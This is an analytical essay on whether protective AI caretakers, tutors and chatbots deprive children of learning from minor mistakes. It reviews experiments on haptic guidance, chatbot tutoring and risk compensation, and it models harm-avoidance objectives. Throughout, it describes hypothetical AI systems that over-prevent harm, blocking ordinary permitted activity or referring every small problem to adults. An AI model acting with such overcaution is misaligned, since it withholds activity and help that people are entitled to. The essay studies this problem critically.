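Sharkey and Sharkey's early warning about robots that restrain children rested partly on a commercial argument. NEC's PaPeRo robot could already send pictures of a child to a parent's phone and locate several children at once from sensors they carried. But a parent who has to keep checking the pictures saves little time, so Sharkey and Sharkey argued that manufacturers would have to let expensive robots act with less supervision in order to sell them. They feared that letting such robots restrain children could start a slippery slope towards "authoritarian robotics".

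An example from Sharkey and Sharkey's later chapter on robot care shows how hard it would be to write rules for a robot carer. They thought it would usually be wrong for a carer to leap on an elderly person who opened a drawer full of kitchen knives, but right to take sharp objects away from a young child and put them out of reach. Taking them away is sensible with a toddler, but a robot that did so with every young child would rule out play with dangerous tools, one of Sandseter's eight categories of risky play.

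Bryson predicted that companies would avoid selling robots as guardians because they wouldn't want to be liable for injuries to children. She expected them to market robots as toys or monitoring devices instead, with disclaimers about adult supervision. Recent products partly match her prediction. Michigan Public's *The Trojan Teddy Bear*, from July 2026, describes startups that put AI chatbots into dolls, action figures and robots and sell them as companions. But a company that did sell a guardian would have the same incentive as a playground manager to prevent every injury.

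Designers of AI toys have to decide when a child should manage alone. *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026) describes two children, aged five and six, playing with an AI stuffed toy they called Gremmy. When its battery ran out, the toy told the five-year-old to find a charger, and he began searching the house. Shah and Murphy-Reuter would have preferred the toy to send him to an adult. That makes sense if he was about to plug in the charger, because a five-year-old may not recognise the danger of a damaged cable. But most children his age can safely look for a missing object, and a toy that referred every small problem to an adult would deprive them of practice at handling such problems themselves.

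### Whether easy company weakens resilience

An AI system may spare children setbacks simply because its makers want it to be pleasant, even if it has no objective to avoid harm. Dana Suskind, a professor of surgery and paediatrics at the University of Chicago, makes this argument in her 2026 book *Human Raised*. According to Michigan Public, she thinks children learn resilience and emotional control through the "productive struggle" of misunderstandings, quarrels and reconciliations. AI companions can be endlessly patient and affirming, so she worries that young children who spend a lot of time with them will be less prepared to deal with other people.

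Neugnot-Cerioli (2026), in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, explains how friction might teach. When a friend reacts in a way a teenager didn't expect, the mismatch prompts her to revise her assumptions and change her behaviour. Children calibrate their judgement on a climbing frame in much the same way. A teenager who makes a cruel joke has a chance to learn that it was cruel if her friend goes quiet, but not if she makes it to a chatbot that always laughs.

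The explanation is plausible, but Neugnot-Cerioli based the report on expert consultations, a workshop and a policy discussion, not on measurements of how teenagers changed after using chatbots. Direct evidence on relationships is especially scarce. Shah and Murphy-Reuter describe a review of more than 30 policy and research documents on children and AI, in which only about 5% of the research explored relationships and attachment.

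Saha and colleagues record a similar concern about automated moderation, in which software steps in when it detects bad behaviour online. It could take over some of parents' responsibility and give children fewer opportunities to develop social resilience. This concern is a prediction from research on virtual-reality platforms, not a measured loss of resilience. Experts and guardians in that research also warned that harsh or unexplained penalties could humiliate children.

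Some studies in the review did find changes in behaviour. In classrooms with AI, children asked the AI questions instead of asking their classmates, and quieter students asked their teachers even fewer questions than before. Some children fell silent when others used the AI's answers to dismiss them. These findings show that AI can displace practice with other people, but they do not show whether the children became less resilient as a result.

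Other people see a benefit in practicing without social consequences. Some participants in Yu and colleagues' interviews thought teenagers could use chatbots to rehearse emotional conversations without embarrassing themselves or hurting anyone. Neugnot-Cerioli also expects anxious or isolated teenagers to benefit from rehearsing, provided the chatbot encourages them to deal with real people.

On this view, a chatbot is like a soft surface under a climbing frame, because it lets a teenager make mistakes with little harm. The comparison works only if she can notice her mistakes, and a chatbot that agrees with everything hides them. A chatbot that realistically played an annoyed friend might let her notice a mistake while sparing her most of the harm. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning shy teenagers to rehearse with an agreeable chatbot or a realistic one, and then comparing how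 they handle a disagreement with another teenager.

Robots can also leave the work to the child. American Scientist's *Child-Robot Interaction* (2020) describes one designed to have bad handwriting. Children corrected its letters because they believed it needed to write clearly to complete a mission, which gave them a chance to improve their own writing. The article also questions whether the Sharkeys' worries are unique to robots, since a child may feel just as isolated beside a parent absorbed in a phone.

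Whether a machine benefits a child also depends on what it replaces. Evers and Farisco, in *On the Possible Impact of Robotic Childcare on Children’s Brain Development*, argue that an emotionally neutral robot may be preferable to a violent carer. Children with physical or cognitive impairments may have no opportunity to play without a machine's help, and Pearson and Borenstein (2013), in *The Intervention of Robot Caregivers and the Cultivation of Children's Capability to Play*, consider how robots could help these children do more. A robot that helped a child reach a climbing frame for the first time would expose her to more risk.

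But Evers and Farisco also warn that a child who spends most of her time with robots may find human emotions frightening and withdraw from people. Bryson, who thought the Sharkeys had exaggerated the danger, had a similar worry that some children may come to prefer robots because they are more predictable than people. She added that such a preference might not be harmful, because a reliable companion could give a child stability and comfort.

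### Whether children will use the restricted versions

A cautious chatbot protects only the children who use it. Hallitschke, Dissanayake and Nguyen (2026), in *Open Problem*, argue that children may choose the unrestricted AI products they are used to over those designed for them. The children's versions are usually released later, often require payment or an adult's permission, and may be less useful. In one survey, more than half of the children who had access to a platform designed for them used a different one most often.

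A national programme in Estonia gave upper-secondary students a learning app called ITI, but they continued to use other platforms more. Students commonly complained about how many questions it asked. Such questions are meant to preserve productive struggle by making students think for themselves, but they may also drive some students away.

Hallitschke and colleagues present their argument as a hypothesis and call for research to measure the effect. Habit may explain much of the effect, since a student who has used ChatGPT for three years may stay with it even if a newer product is just as permissive. The claim that dull playgrounds drive children somewhere more dangerous is also untested.

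OpenAI's approach avoids part of the problem by applying restrictions within a product that teenagers already use. Teenagers can still switch to a competitor or try to pass as adults. Those who did so to escape rules about minor risks would also lose the protections against serious ones.

### The rules that developers write

Developers also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic uses one such document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), to train its Claude models. The January 2026 version states that users of Anthropic's own Claude app must be at least 18, but that minors may reach Claude through other companies' products. If there are signs that a user is a minor, Claude should lean towards age-appropriate answers, but it should not guess anyone's age from inconclusive evidence.

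The constitution's guidance on wellbeing and paternalism is mostly about users in general. Claude should give weight to people's long-term flourishing as well as what they want now, and should not encourage reliance that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. The constitution also describes paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally favour their autonomy. These principles could justify letting a child struggle, but they don't specify how much autonomy a 12-year-old should have. The constitution's discussion of learning from mistakes concerns Claude's own mistakes.

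OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In March 2026, OpenAI said that one of its aims is to prevent its models from causing "serious harm", which seems to leave room for minor harm. It also said it doesn't want models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative, because it values human autonomy. A model that followed this approach would have less reason to override people for their own good.

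The rules for teenagers are more protective. OpenAI added principles for users under 18 in December 2025, with four commitments:

- Put teenagers' safety first, even when it may conflict with other goals.
- Encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help.
- Treat teenagers as teenagers, without condescending to them or treating them as adults.
- Be transparent and set clear expectations.

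The commitment to safety has no explicit exception for minor harm, although a model that prevented every small setback would probably be condescending. The version for ChatGPT for Teens adds that the model should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The stated purpose of these rules is to support healthy relationships, but they may also expose teenagers to setbacks by leading them back to other people.

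Suppose a 15-year-old has fallen out with a friend and asks a chatbot to write an apology for her to copy and send. Under OpenAI's commitments, the model could encourage her to talk to the friend or ask a parent for advice. Under Anthropic's constitution, it would have to judge whether she would later be glad that she had relied on it. ChatGPT for Teens is designed to steer her towards doing the work herself if she asks for an essay to hand in at school. None of these provisions clearly calls for a model to steer her towards writing the apology herself, even clumsily, and finding out how her friend reacts.

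## Experiments in which help or protection removes errors

In experiments on skills such as steering, algebra and chess, researchers give some learners help that prevents mistakes, then take it away and compare how well everyone does alone. These experiments come closer to testing a protective AI caretaker than studies of parents or playgrounds do, because a machine gives the help and the researchers decide who gets it. But these skills are simpler than settling a quarrel. Nobody has tested whether a teenager who writes her own clumsy apology handles the next quarrel better than one who copies a chatbot's.

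### Robots that keep a learner on course

In haptic guidance, a robotic arm or joystick holds a person's hand to the correct path while she practises a movement, much as a mechanical arm might steady a girl on a climbing frame. This usually improves performance during practice, but the improvement often disappears once the guidance stops. *Interaction with a reactive partner improves learning in contrast to passive guidance* (Ivanova, Eden and colleagues, 2022) compared several kinds of help on a tracking task. Guidance along a set path produced the best performance during training but hindered learning. Help from a human partner, or from a robot that reacted as a human would, did not hinder learning.

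*A robotic wheelchair trainer* (Marchal-Crespo, Furumasu and Reinkensmeyer, 2010) describes the guidance hypothesis, an old idea that too much help impairs learning because the learner never has to work out how to correct her errors.

One reason is slacking, in which the learner lets the machine do the work. She needn't decide to be lazy, because people's movements tend to become less effortful whenever their errors are small. Researchers in rehabilitation robotics describe this with a simple model. Let u be the learner's effort on one try and e the size of her error. Her effort on the next try is

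u_next = fu + ge

where f is a little below 1 and g is how strongly she responds to errors. If a robot keeps e at zero, only the first term is left, and her effort shrinks with every try. With f at 0.9, a made-up value, it would fall to about 35% of its original level after ten tries.

Assist-as-needed control is meant to prevent slacking. The robot's help, a, follows a similar rule:

a_next = ha + ke

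Here k is how strongly the robot responds to errors. Designers make h smaller than f, so when the learner is doing well, the robot's help fades faster than her effort does. Some errors then return, and she has to work again. If the errors become large, the help increases.

Guidance causes problems besides slacking. According to *Haptic Guidance Needs to Be Intuitive Not Just Informative*, people adapt to the guidance itself, and this adaptation interferes with their movements once the guidance is gone. *Promoting Motor Variability During Robotic Assistance Enhances Motor Learning of Dynamic Tasks* adds that a fixed path removes the variation between tries, which is important for learning, and that relying on the robot can keep people from feeling how an object behaves. For example, if a robot steadies someone's hand while she carries a full cup of coffee, she may never learn how the coffee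 sloshes. In the research the second paper cites, guidance helped low-skilled learners and people doing simple tasks but hampered more skilled learners.

Some researchers instead program the robot to push learners further off course, a method called error amplification. In *It Pays to Go Off-Track*, an experiment on tracing curves, practice with amplified errors helped people learn. One argument for avoiding errors is that people may remember a wrong movement and repeat it. Parents would not want a machine to make a climbing child unsteady, but the experiment is evidence against the assumption that practice with fewer errors is always better.

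### Children learning to steer a wheelchair

Marchal-Crespo and colleagues built a powered wheelchair to test guidance on children. A camera on the wheelchair tracked a black line on the floor, and whenever the child steered off the line, the joystick pushed the child's hand towards the correct position. Twenty-two children without disabilities, aged about three to nine, drove around a 19-metre circuit and tried to catch a small robot in a game of tag.

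The researchers randomly chose half of the children to drive for ten minutes without guidance. The others drove for 50 seconds without it, seven and a half minutes with it, and a final 100 seconds without it. The guidance weakened steadily, with a time constant of 4.63 minutes, so by the end of the guided part its strength was about

e^(−7.5 / 4.63) ≈ 0.20

or a fifth of what it had been at the start.

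In the last 50 seconds, when nobody had help, the guided children followed the line more accurately than the unguided children, who hadn't measurably improved. Marchal-Crespo and colleagues suggest that the unguided children quickly learned to drive adequately but couldn't work out how to get better, while the joystick showed the guided children when to start a turn. The guidance may also have made the task less overwhelming. According to "challenge point" theory, people learn most when a task is neither too easy nor too hard, so help can benefit a beginner and hold back someone more skilled. In the team's earlier research on adults in a simulated wheelchair, guidance helped the least skilled drivers most.

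The experiment was small, and the final test came within two minutes of the guidance ending. One guided child dropped out because she was afraid, which left ten. No group had guidance at full strength throughout, so the results can't show that the guidance worked because it faded. The joystick also vibrated when guided children cut a corner, but not when the others did, so the guided children may have learned partly from being alerted to their errors rather than from having them corrected.

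The guidance also faded on a fixed schedule, regardless of how well a child was driving. Steering errors rose in the later guided laps, and the researchers suspected that some slower learners had lost the help too early. An AI caretaker that reduced its help by age alone would likewise ignore how well each child was doing.

The wheelchair is still a useful model for a caretaker because it treated errors and injuries differently. Sensors at the front stopped it before it hit an obstacle. A child who left the line wasn't hurt, but the chair slowed to half speed and the little robot got away. By contrast, many "smart" wheelchairs do some of the steering in everyday use, and Marchal-Crespo and colleagues warn that this could unintentionally keep people from learning to drive. They also tested their trainer on an eight-year-old girl with cerebral palsy, whose steering improved by a larger percentage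 than the other children's. She is only one case, but some children may need a machine's help to try at all.

### Chatbots in a maths class

A machine can remove errors from schoolwork by supplying the answers. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on this with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised problems and then took an exam on very similar ones without books or laptops.

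The classes differed only in how students practiced. One group had their textbooks and notes. A second group could also use a plain chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third group used the same model with instructions to give hints instead of answers. Teachers also supplied this version with correct solutions and common mistakes. The table gives scores out of 100, based on the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The scores for the two AI groups are the first group's average plus the estimated effect of the AI.

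| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor that gives hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor more than doubled practice scores but left exam scores almost unchanged.

Bastani and colleagues concluded that students did worse on the exam mainly because they had used the plain chatbot as a crutch. Students most often asked it, "What is the answer?" Its mistakes could also have misled them, since it was right only about half the time, but exam losses weren't clearly larger on the kinds of problem it tended to get wrong. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which would mislead fewer students but make copying more tempting.

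The tutor gave hints instead of answers, but unlike the plain chatbot, it also had the correct solutions. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences, so it suggests but doesn't establish that hints are safer than answers. Students who used the tutor were also no better at mathematics afterwards than students who used textbooks.

The students who had used the plain chatbot didn't realize they had learned less, and those who had used the tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam. A developer who judged an AI caretaker by how smoothly children climbed with its help, or by how much they felt they were learning, could easily miss that they were getting worse at climbing alone.

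### Giving up sooner

Help may also affect how long people keep trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 adults in all. Some participants answered questions with an AI assistant that would give them the solution if asked. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more questions to answer alone. Participants could skip any question without losing money, so the researchers treated skipping as giving up.

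| Final questions | Solved after using AI | Solved without earlier AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without earlier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone with the assistant could reach three by copying its answers. In the second experiment, they used a pretest without AI instead. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to six, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

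In the second experiment, 61% of those with the assistant said they had mainly asked it for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without the assistant. People chose how to use the assistant, so this doesn't establish that hints are harmless. The few who ignored it solved 89%, more than the group without it, which suggests that the most able or determined people were less inclined to ask for answers.

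Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss of persistence. Instant answers may make ordinary effort feel slow, and people who never struggle alone may not find out what they can do. The second explanation resembles calibration, except that the learner is judging her persistence instead of her reach. Preschoolers also persisted less after an adult took over a puzzle, so the effect may not be limited to AI or to adult learners. But giving up on a fraction problem that earns no extra money is a very mild failure, and the researchers didn't test whether the effect lasted until the next day.

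### Help on request and help after a mistake

A three-month experiment with chess clubs gives designers a reason to be cautious about letting children decide when they need help as a way to avoid these losses. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes how Hamsa Bastani and two colleagues gave every player automatic tips at important moments. One randomly chosen group could also ask for help whenever they liked, and could even ask for the best next move. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, 216 club members took part, about half of them aged 18 or younger.

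The players who could ask for help improved by 30%, and the others by 64%. The difference was still there weeks after the training ended. The players who could ask for help did so sparingly at first, but by the end they asked for the best move every three or four moves. Strong players overused the help too. Some players told the researchers they knew that asking so often was bad for them.

Both groups had AI tips, so the experiment doesn't show that players learn best with no help. It does complicate the case for letting a child decide when to switch on the mechanical arm. Having control might make her less afraid of heights, but she might also call for the arm at every difficult rung.

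Another option is to let the child make a mistake and help her afterwards. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tried this with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Tennessee. All the pupils used the same mathematics software, but a random half also had an AI tutor that avoided giving direct answers. When a pupil made her first mistake, the tutor took her through the problem step by step. Some pupils also had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, so copying one answer wasn't enough.

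Among pupils who had to meet that requirement, the tutor raised the chance that the attempt after a mistake was correct by 8.5 percentage points. Pupils with the tutor needed about one fewer attempt to get back to a correct answer but took almost three minutes longer. A week later, without help, 40.2% of them correctly answered a question on the first topic they had practised, compared with 37.0% of those who hadn't had the tutor. The difference was small and could be due to chance (P = 0.065), although ordinary practice on that topic without AI added only about four percentage points in the same experiment.

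This tutor responded only after the pupil had made an error, like a mechanical arm that closes only after a child's hand has slipped. But an arm on a climbing frame has less than a second to act, while a wrong answer can stay on the screen for as long as the pupil needs.

Children may also ignore help that makes them do the work. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial of Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Khanmigo is an AI tutor, which the researchers set up to coach pupils instead of answering for them. Being assigned to practice with Khanmigo raised mathematics scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as the same practice does without AI. The typical pupil wrote to the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which she made a mistake. The chess players asked for help far too often, perhaps because their help ended the problem at once,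 whereas Khanmigo's questions prolonged it.

### Safety gear and risk compensation

Helmets and kneepads reduce the harm from mistakes but don't prevent them. Children who wear them might make more mistakes because of risk compensation, the idea that people take more risks when they feel safer and so lose some of the benefit of the protection.

For *Understanding children's injury-risk behavior* (2007), Barbara Morrongiello's team filmed children aged 7 to 12 running an obstacle course twice, once in safety gear and once without it. The children ran the course in the opposite direction the second time, so that practice would help them less. In the gear, they ran faster and fell, tripped and bumped into things more often. The change was greatest among thrill-seekers. Bulky gear could have caused some of the trips, but it would be more likely to slow children down than to speed them up.

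Morrongiello, Lasenby and Walpole asked children what they would do in various imaginary situations. In every one, the children said they would take more risks if they wore protective gear. Some thought the gear would protect them from any injury. Others thought it would make them better at the activity, which is a more worrying mistake because it confuses protection with skill. A girl who has always climbed within reach of a mechanical arm could make the same mistake.

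Protection may increase risk-taking even when people aren't thinking about it. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, told adults that they were wearing a mount for an eye tracker, which was a bicycle helmet for some and a baseball cap for others. Those in helmets took more risks on a laboratory task in which the helmet offered no protection. But this is a priming experiment, in which an unnoticed cue changes behaviour, and other researchers have failed to replicate many priming results.

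Studies of ordinary cycling mostly contradict the theory. In a 2019 systematic review, Mahsa Esmaeilikia and colleagues found that 18 of 23 studies gave no support to the idea that helmets make cyclists take more risks. In many of them, helmeted cyclists rode more safely. Cautious people may be more likely to wear a helmet, which could hide a small increase in risk-taking, but a large one should have been easier to find.

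Compensation would also have to be large to cancel out the protection. Suppose gear prevents a share g of the injuries that falls would otherwise cause, and a child wearing it increases her number of falls by a share c. Her injuries are then multiplied by

(1 − g)(1 + c)

If the gear prevents half of the injuries, a child would have to fall twice as often to cancel the benefit. The obstacle course experiment shows that children take some extra risk when they wear gear, but it doesn't show that they take close to enough to double their falls.

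A little risk compensation might be good for learning, because a child who runs faster and falls more often gets more practice at judging her limits. But she may take the same risks when the protection is missing. She can easily tell that she isn't wearing kneepads, but she may not know that she is no longer in a camera's view or that a robot's battery is flat. Researchers could study this by having children practise in protective gear for several weeks and then filming them without it.

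### Attempts and their results

Across these experiments, learning seems to depend most on whether the learner still makes an attempt and finds out how it went. A student who copies an answer makes no attempt. When a robot holds a person's hand to a path, she moves but can't tell where her hand would have gone without the robot. The wheelchair trainer and the tutor that stepped in after mistakes preserved both the attempt and its result, and neither made learners perform worse on their own. The simulated walking robot also learned well when the penalty for falling was small, but it was always free to fall.

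This pattern appears across very different tasks, but it is not an established rule. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues reviewed 52 papers on the effects of generative AI in education. They found that handing work over to AI can reduce learning, but that studies of when to offer help gave inconsistent results.

Help can also teach things that practice wouldn't. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it, some with AI and some without. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without help, and kept this advantage a week later. Students can ask a chatbot to explain facts they would be unlikely to discover by making mistakes. Similarly, a caretaker could tell a child how to recognise a rotten branch, which she could otherwise learn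 only by encountering a dangerous one.

Most of the experiments were short, but a caretaker might help a child for years. The best evidence on longer use isn't experimental. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed almost three years of data from a mathematics platform after the release of ChatGPT. Students spent less time on problems that were easy to paste into a chatbot and did worse on that kind of problem in supervised tests. The loss evidently didn't disappear as students got used to AI, but they could choose whether to copy, so the study doesn't test what happens when a machine stops children from trying.

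None of these experiments measured how well a child recovers from a setback. Walker and colleagues found some evidence that AI tools can improve resilience, but it came from college-age students using tools designed to support their wellbeing.

The experiments also didn't compare painful mistakes with painless ones, so they can't rule out the strong form of the claim about minor harm. They show that people can learn from mistakes when all they lose is a mark, a game or a few seconds in a wheelchair. But a lost game and a failed attempt are minor harms, so a caretaker that prevented all minor harm would prevent these mistakes too.

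## How a harm-avoidance objective can be limited

A caretaker whose only goal was to minimise harm during its watch would always choose more prevention, just as a playground manager judged only by injuries would remove all risk. Making bruises count for less wouldn't solve the problem, because if the caretaker's objective gives no value to climbing, even a tiny risk of harm is enough reason to prevent it.

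A caretaker that aims to avoid harm has a reason to hold back only when stepping in would itself cause harm. *Tangles* (2025), a paper on physical collisions, points out that pulling out of a tackle in sport can be more dangerous than going through with it. Similarly, a mechanical arm that grabbed a girl as she climbed might wrench her shoulder. But the caretaker could also avoid that injury by never letting her climb.

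### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A scrape counts as 1 unit of harm and a serious injury as 1,000. A child makes 200 climbs under the caretaker's supervision. If nobody steps in, each climb has a 5% chance of a scrape and a 1 in 20,000 chance of a serious injury. Later in life, she has 500 unsupervised encounters with things like high walls and trees, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious injury. Practice in childhood halves that later risk.

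| Policy | Scrapes in care | Serious injuries in care | Serious injuries later | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prevention | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| No prevention | 10 | 10 | 25 | 45 |
| Selective prevention (stops 90% of serious injuries, allows scrapes) | 10 | 1 | 25 | 36 |

Full prevention has the worst overall outcome, even though the child never gets hurt while in care. Selective prevention has the best because the child still gets all the practice and avoids most of the serious harm.

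The ranking depends on how much practice helps. Let q be the share by which it cuts later risk. Selective prevention beats full prevention if

10 + 1 + 50(1 − q) < 50

so practice has to cut later risk by more than 22%. No prevention costs 20 in care instead of 11, so it beats full prevention only if practice cuts later risk by more than 40%. No study has measured this figure, not even the virtual-traffic study or the play trials.

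The weight given to a scrape matters almost as much. If a scrape counted as 2.4 units of harm instead of 1, selective and full prevention would lead to the same total harm. If scrapes counted as zero, selective prevention would be better as long as practice cut later risk by more than 2%. Two people could therefore agree about every serious injury in the example and still choose different policies because one gives scrapes more weight.

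The example also assumes that the caretaker can prevent serious injuries without interrupting the practice. Suppose instead that its false alarms interrupt a share k of all climbs, and the child loses practice in proportion. Each interruption saves a possible scrape but adds to later risk, and the total cost becomes

36 + 15k

If the caretaker interrupted more than 60% of climbs, it would do worse than no prevention at all.

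### How the choice of objective changes the policy

The same three policies come out in a different order depending on what the objective counts.

| Objective | Policy it favours in the example |
|---|---|
| Least harm during care | Full prevention |
| Least harm during care and afterwards | Selective prevention |
| Least harm during care and afterwards, with a scrape costing 3 | Full prevention |
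| Least serious harm during care, ignoring scrapes | Full prevention |
| Most practice, with at most 0.005 expected serious injuries in care | Selective prevention |
| Most practice, with no limit on injuries | Selective and no prevention tie |

The most direct remedy is to lengthen the objective's time horizon so that it also counts later harm. In the example, the caretaker would have to count at least 220 of the 500 later encounters before selective prevention matched full prevention, so looking a year or two ahead might make no difference. Liu and colleagues describe current AI systems as "short-sighted collaborators", optimised to give complete answers at once.

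A short trial could also mislead a developer about the long run. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a learner whose skill grows through practice and errors and decays when she hands work over to AI. She relies on the AI more whenever work with it seems to go better than work alone. In the model, the AI's help can raise her performance at first but leave her worse off in the end than if she had never had it. A more capable AI can make handing over work look beneficial for longer, while increasing the risk that she eventually loses the skill. These findings come from mathematical analysis, not from observing children, but they mean that good early results wouldn't show that a caretaker was harmless.

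Later harm is also hard to measure. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for people's wellbeing, discusses the objection that long-term follow-ups may be sparse and biased and may encourage intrusive data collection. It accepts that measurement is difficult and proposes collecting minimal data from people who opt in. Measurement would be even harder for a caretaker's developer, because the injuries that matter might happen 20 years after a family stopped using the product.

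A long horizon can also fail by favoring lifelong supervision. The harm of 50 under full prevention comes entirely from unsupervised encounters, so a caretaker could reduce it to almost nothing by never leaving the child. Designers would have to rule this out separately, for instance by fixing the age at which supervision ends.

**A weighted penalty.** Another approach is to reward the caretaker for what the child gains from climbing and subtract a penalty for harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, write such an objective as

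V = U − λh

where U is how well things turn out for the person, h is the harm that the system causes, and λ is how much extra weight harm receives. With λ at zero, the system would accept any harm that came with an equal benefit. Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, gives a reason to set it higher: morally, preventing harm seems to matter more than providing benefits of comparable or even greater size.

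Richens and colleagues tested their objective on a model of dosing for aripiprazole, a schizophrenia drug. The dose with the greatest average benefit was 19.3 milligrams a day. With λ at 100, the best dose fell to 17.3. In their model, a lower dose could remove 90% of the expected harm while giving up only 2% of the benefit. If climbing were similar, a caretaker could remove most of the serious risk while giving up little practice, but nobody has worked out this trade-off for climbing.

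Any penalty has the weakness that the designer must choose its size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text on training systems with rewards, gives the example of a penalty of 100 for a collision. The system may still collide if it expects a larger reward elsewhere, if the designer has chosen the wrong scale, or if it misjudges an unfamiliar situation. A caretaker would let the child climb on an icy frame if the penalty were too small, but would stop her at the second rung if it were too large. Raising the penalty for a scrape from 1 to 3 was enough to reverse the choice in the example.

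The penalty's effect also depends on whether it measures how often people get hurt or how badly. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the "harm rate", the share of people who do worse under one action than another, from the "harm value", the size of their expected loss. A caretaker that minimised the rate would count a graze the same as a fractured skull. In the example, it would favour full prevention, because ten scrapes far outnumber the small fraction of a serious injury that practice prevents on average.

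**A constraint on serious harm.** Designers can instead set a limit on serious harm and leave the child free below it. The usual mathematical form is a constrained Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions that keeps rewards and costs in separate accounts. The system chooses its actions to

maximise the expected total of r, subject to the expected total of c ≤ d

Here r could be the child's practice, c the expected number of serious injuries, and d the highest number the designer will tolerate. If d were 0.005 over the 200 climbs, allowing every climb would exceed the limit, with 0.01 expected serious injuries, while selective prevention would stay well within it, with 0.001. Scrapes wouldn't enter the calculation, and no amount of practice could justify exceeding the limit.

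If the limit d is zero, the only permitted policy is to forbid climbing, because every climb has some chance of a serious injury. If d is generous, the caretaker may use up the whole allowance, since it gains nothing by staying further below the limit. Because the limit applies to an average, a system could also satisfy it by being very strict with most children and careless with a few. Designers might prefer to learn the limit from people instead of choosing it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) deals with cases where the system has to infer both the cost and the limit. If the people consulted were anxious parents, the system would probably infer a limit close to zero.

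A **severity threshold** tells the caretaker to ignore minor harm and minimise serious harm. The table shows that a caretaker with only this rule still chooses full prevention, because stopping the climb is the surest way to avoid a 1 in 20,000 chance of a serious injury. The threshold gives the child more freedom only when it is combined with something else, such as a longer horizon or a tolerated level of serious risk.

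Ignoring injuries below a set probability creates the opposite problem. If the caretaker ignored any chance below 1 in 10,000, it would ignore every climb in the example, although the 200 climbs together carry about a 1 in 100 chance of a serious injury. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses how people treat small probabilities inconsistently, sometimes ignoring them and sometimes giving them too much weight. A caretaker trained on human judgements could pick up either habit. Small harms can also accumulate. If a system discarded each afternoon of teasing as too minor to count, it would miss the combined harm of 100 afternoons, which may not be minor.

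### Letting freedom grow with skill

A single limit can't suit both a toddler and a ten-year-old, so a designer might raise it as the child shows that she can handle more. Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, took the idea from how adults teach children to cycle. The child starts with training wheels, then rides with an adult ready to catch her, then alone in elbow and knee guards, and finally without protection. She moves on when she has performed well enough at the current stage.

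They applied this to software learners, using an automatic teacher that moves a learner to safety whenever it enters a dangerous situation. The teacher doesn't need to know how to do the task, just as an adult who can't ride a bicycle can still catch a child who falls off one. It tries a sequence of safeguards on one learner, measures how well that learner ends up performing, and adjusts the sequence for the next. In two simulated environments, learners with a teacher performed at least as well as those without one and were much safer while they learned. The method would suit children less well, because the teacher improves by trying imperfect sequences on its early pupils.

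The most useful part for a caretaker is how Turchetta and colleagues count rescues. The learner loses no reward when the teacher steps in, but each rescue counts against a fixed allowance. Let κ be the rate of disasters that the designer would tolerate from a learner on its own. If the learner's rate of rescues, τ, and its rate of disasters in spite of the teacher, κ′, satisfy

τ + κ′ ≤ κ

then the learner is safe enough without the teacher. On the climbing frame, a girl whom the arm has caught five times hasn't shown that she can climb safely, even if she has never had a bruise. A caretaker that looked only at injuries would give her more freedom just as she was coming to depend on it.

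A caretaker can't prove from a girl's climbing record that she is safe from rare accidents. If something has not happened in n tries, statisticians can be about 95% confident that its rate is below 3/n. To show with that confidence that her chance of a serious fall was below 1 in 20,000, the caretaker would need to watch about 60,000 climbs without a serious fall or a rescue. After 200 climbs, it could show only that her chance was below 1.5%, so it would have to rely on more frequent signs of skill, such as how often her hand slips, how accurately she judges her reach and whether she can get down.

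An allowance based on skill could also hold back timid children. A girl who never tries the third rung never shows that she can manage it, so her allowance does not grow. Skill in one activity also may not transfer to another. Experienced crawlers, for example, can step off drops when they start to walk. Designers would need to give each new activity its own starting allowance, large enough for a beginner to make some mistakes.

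### Rewarding what the child will be able to do

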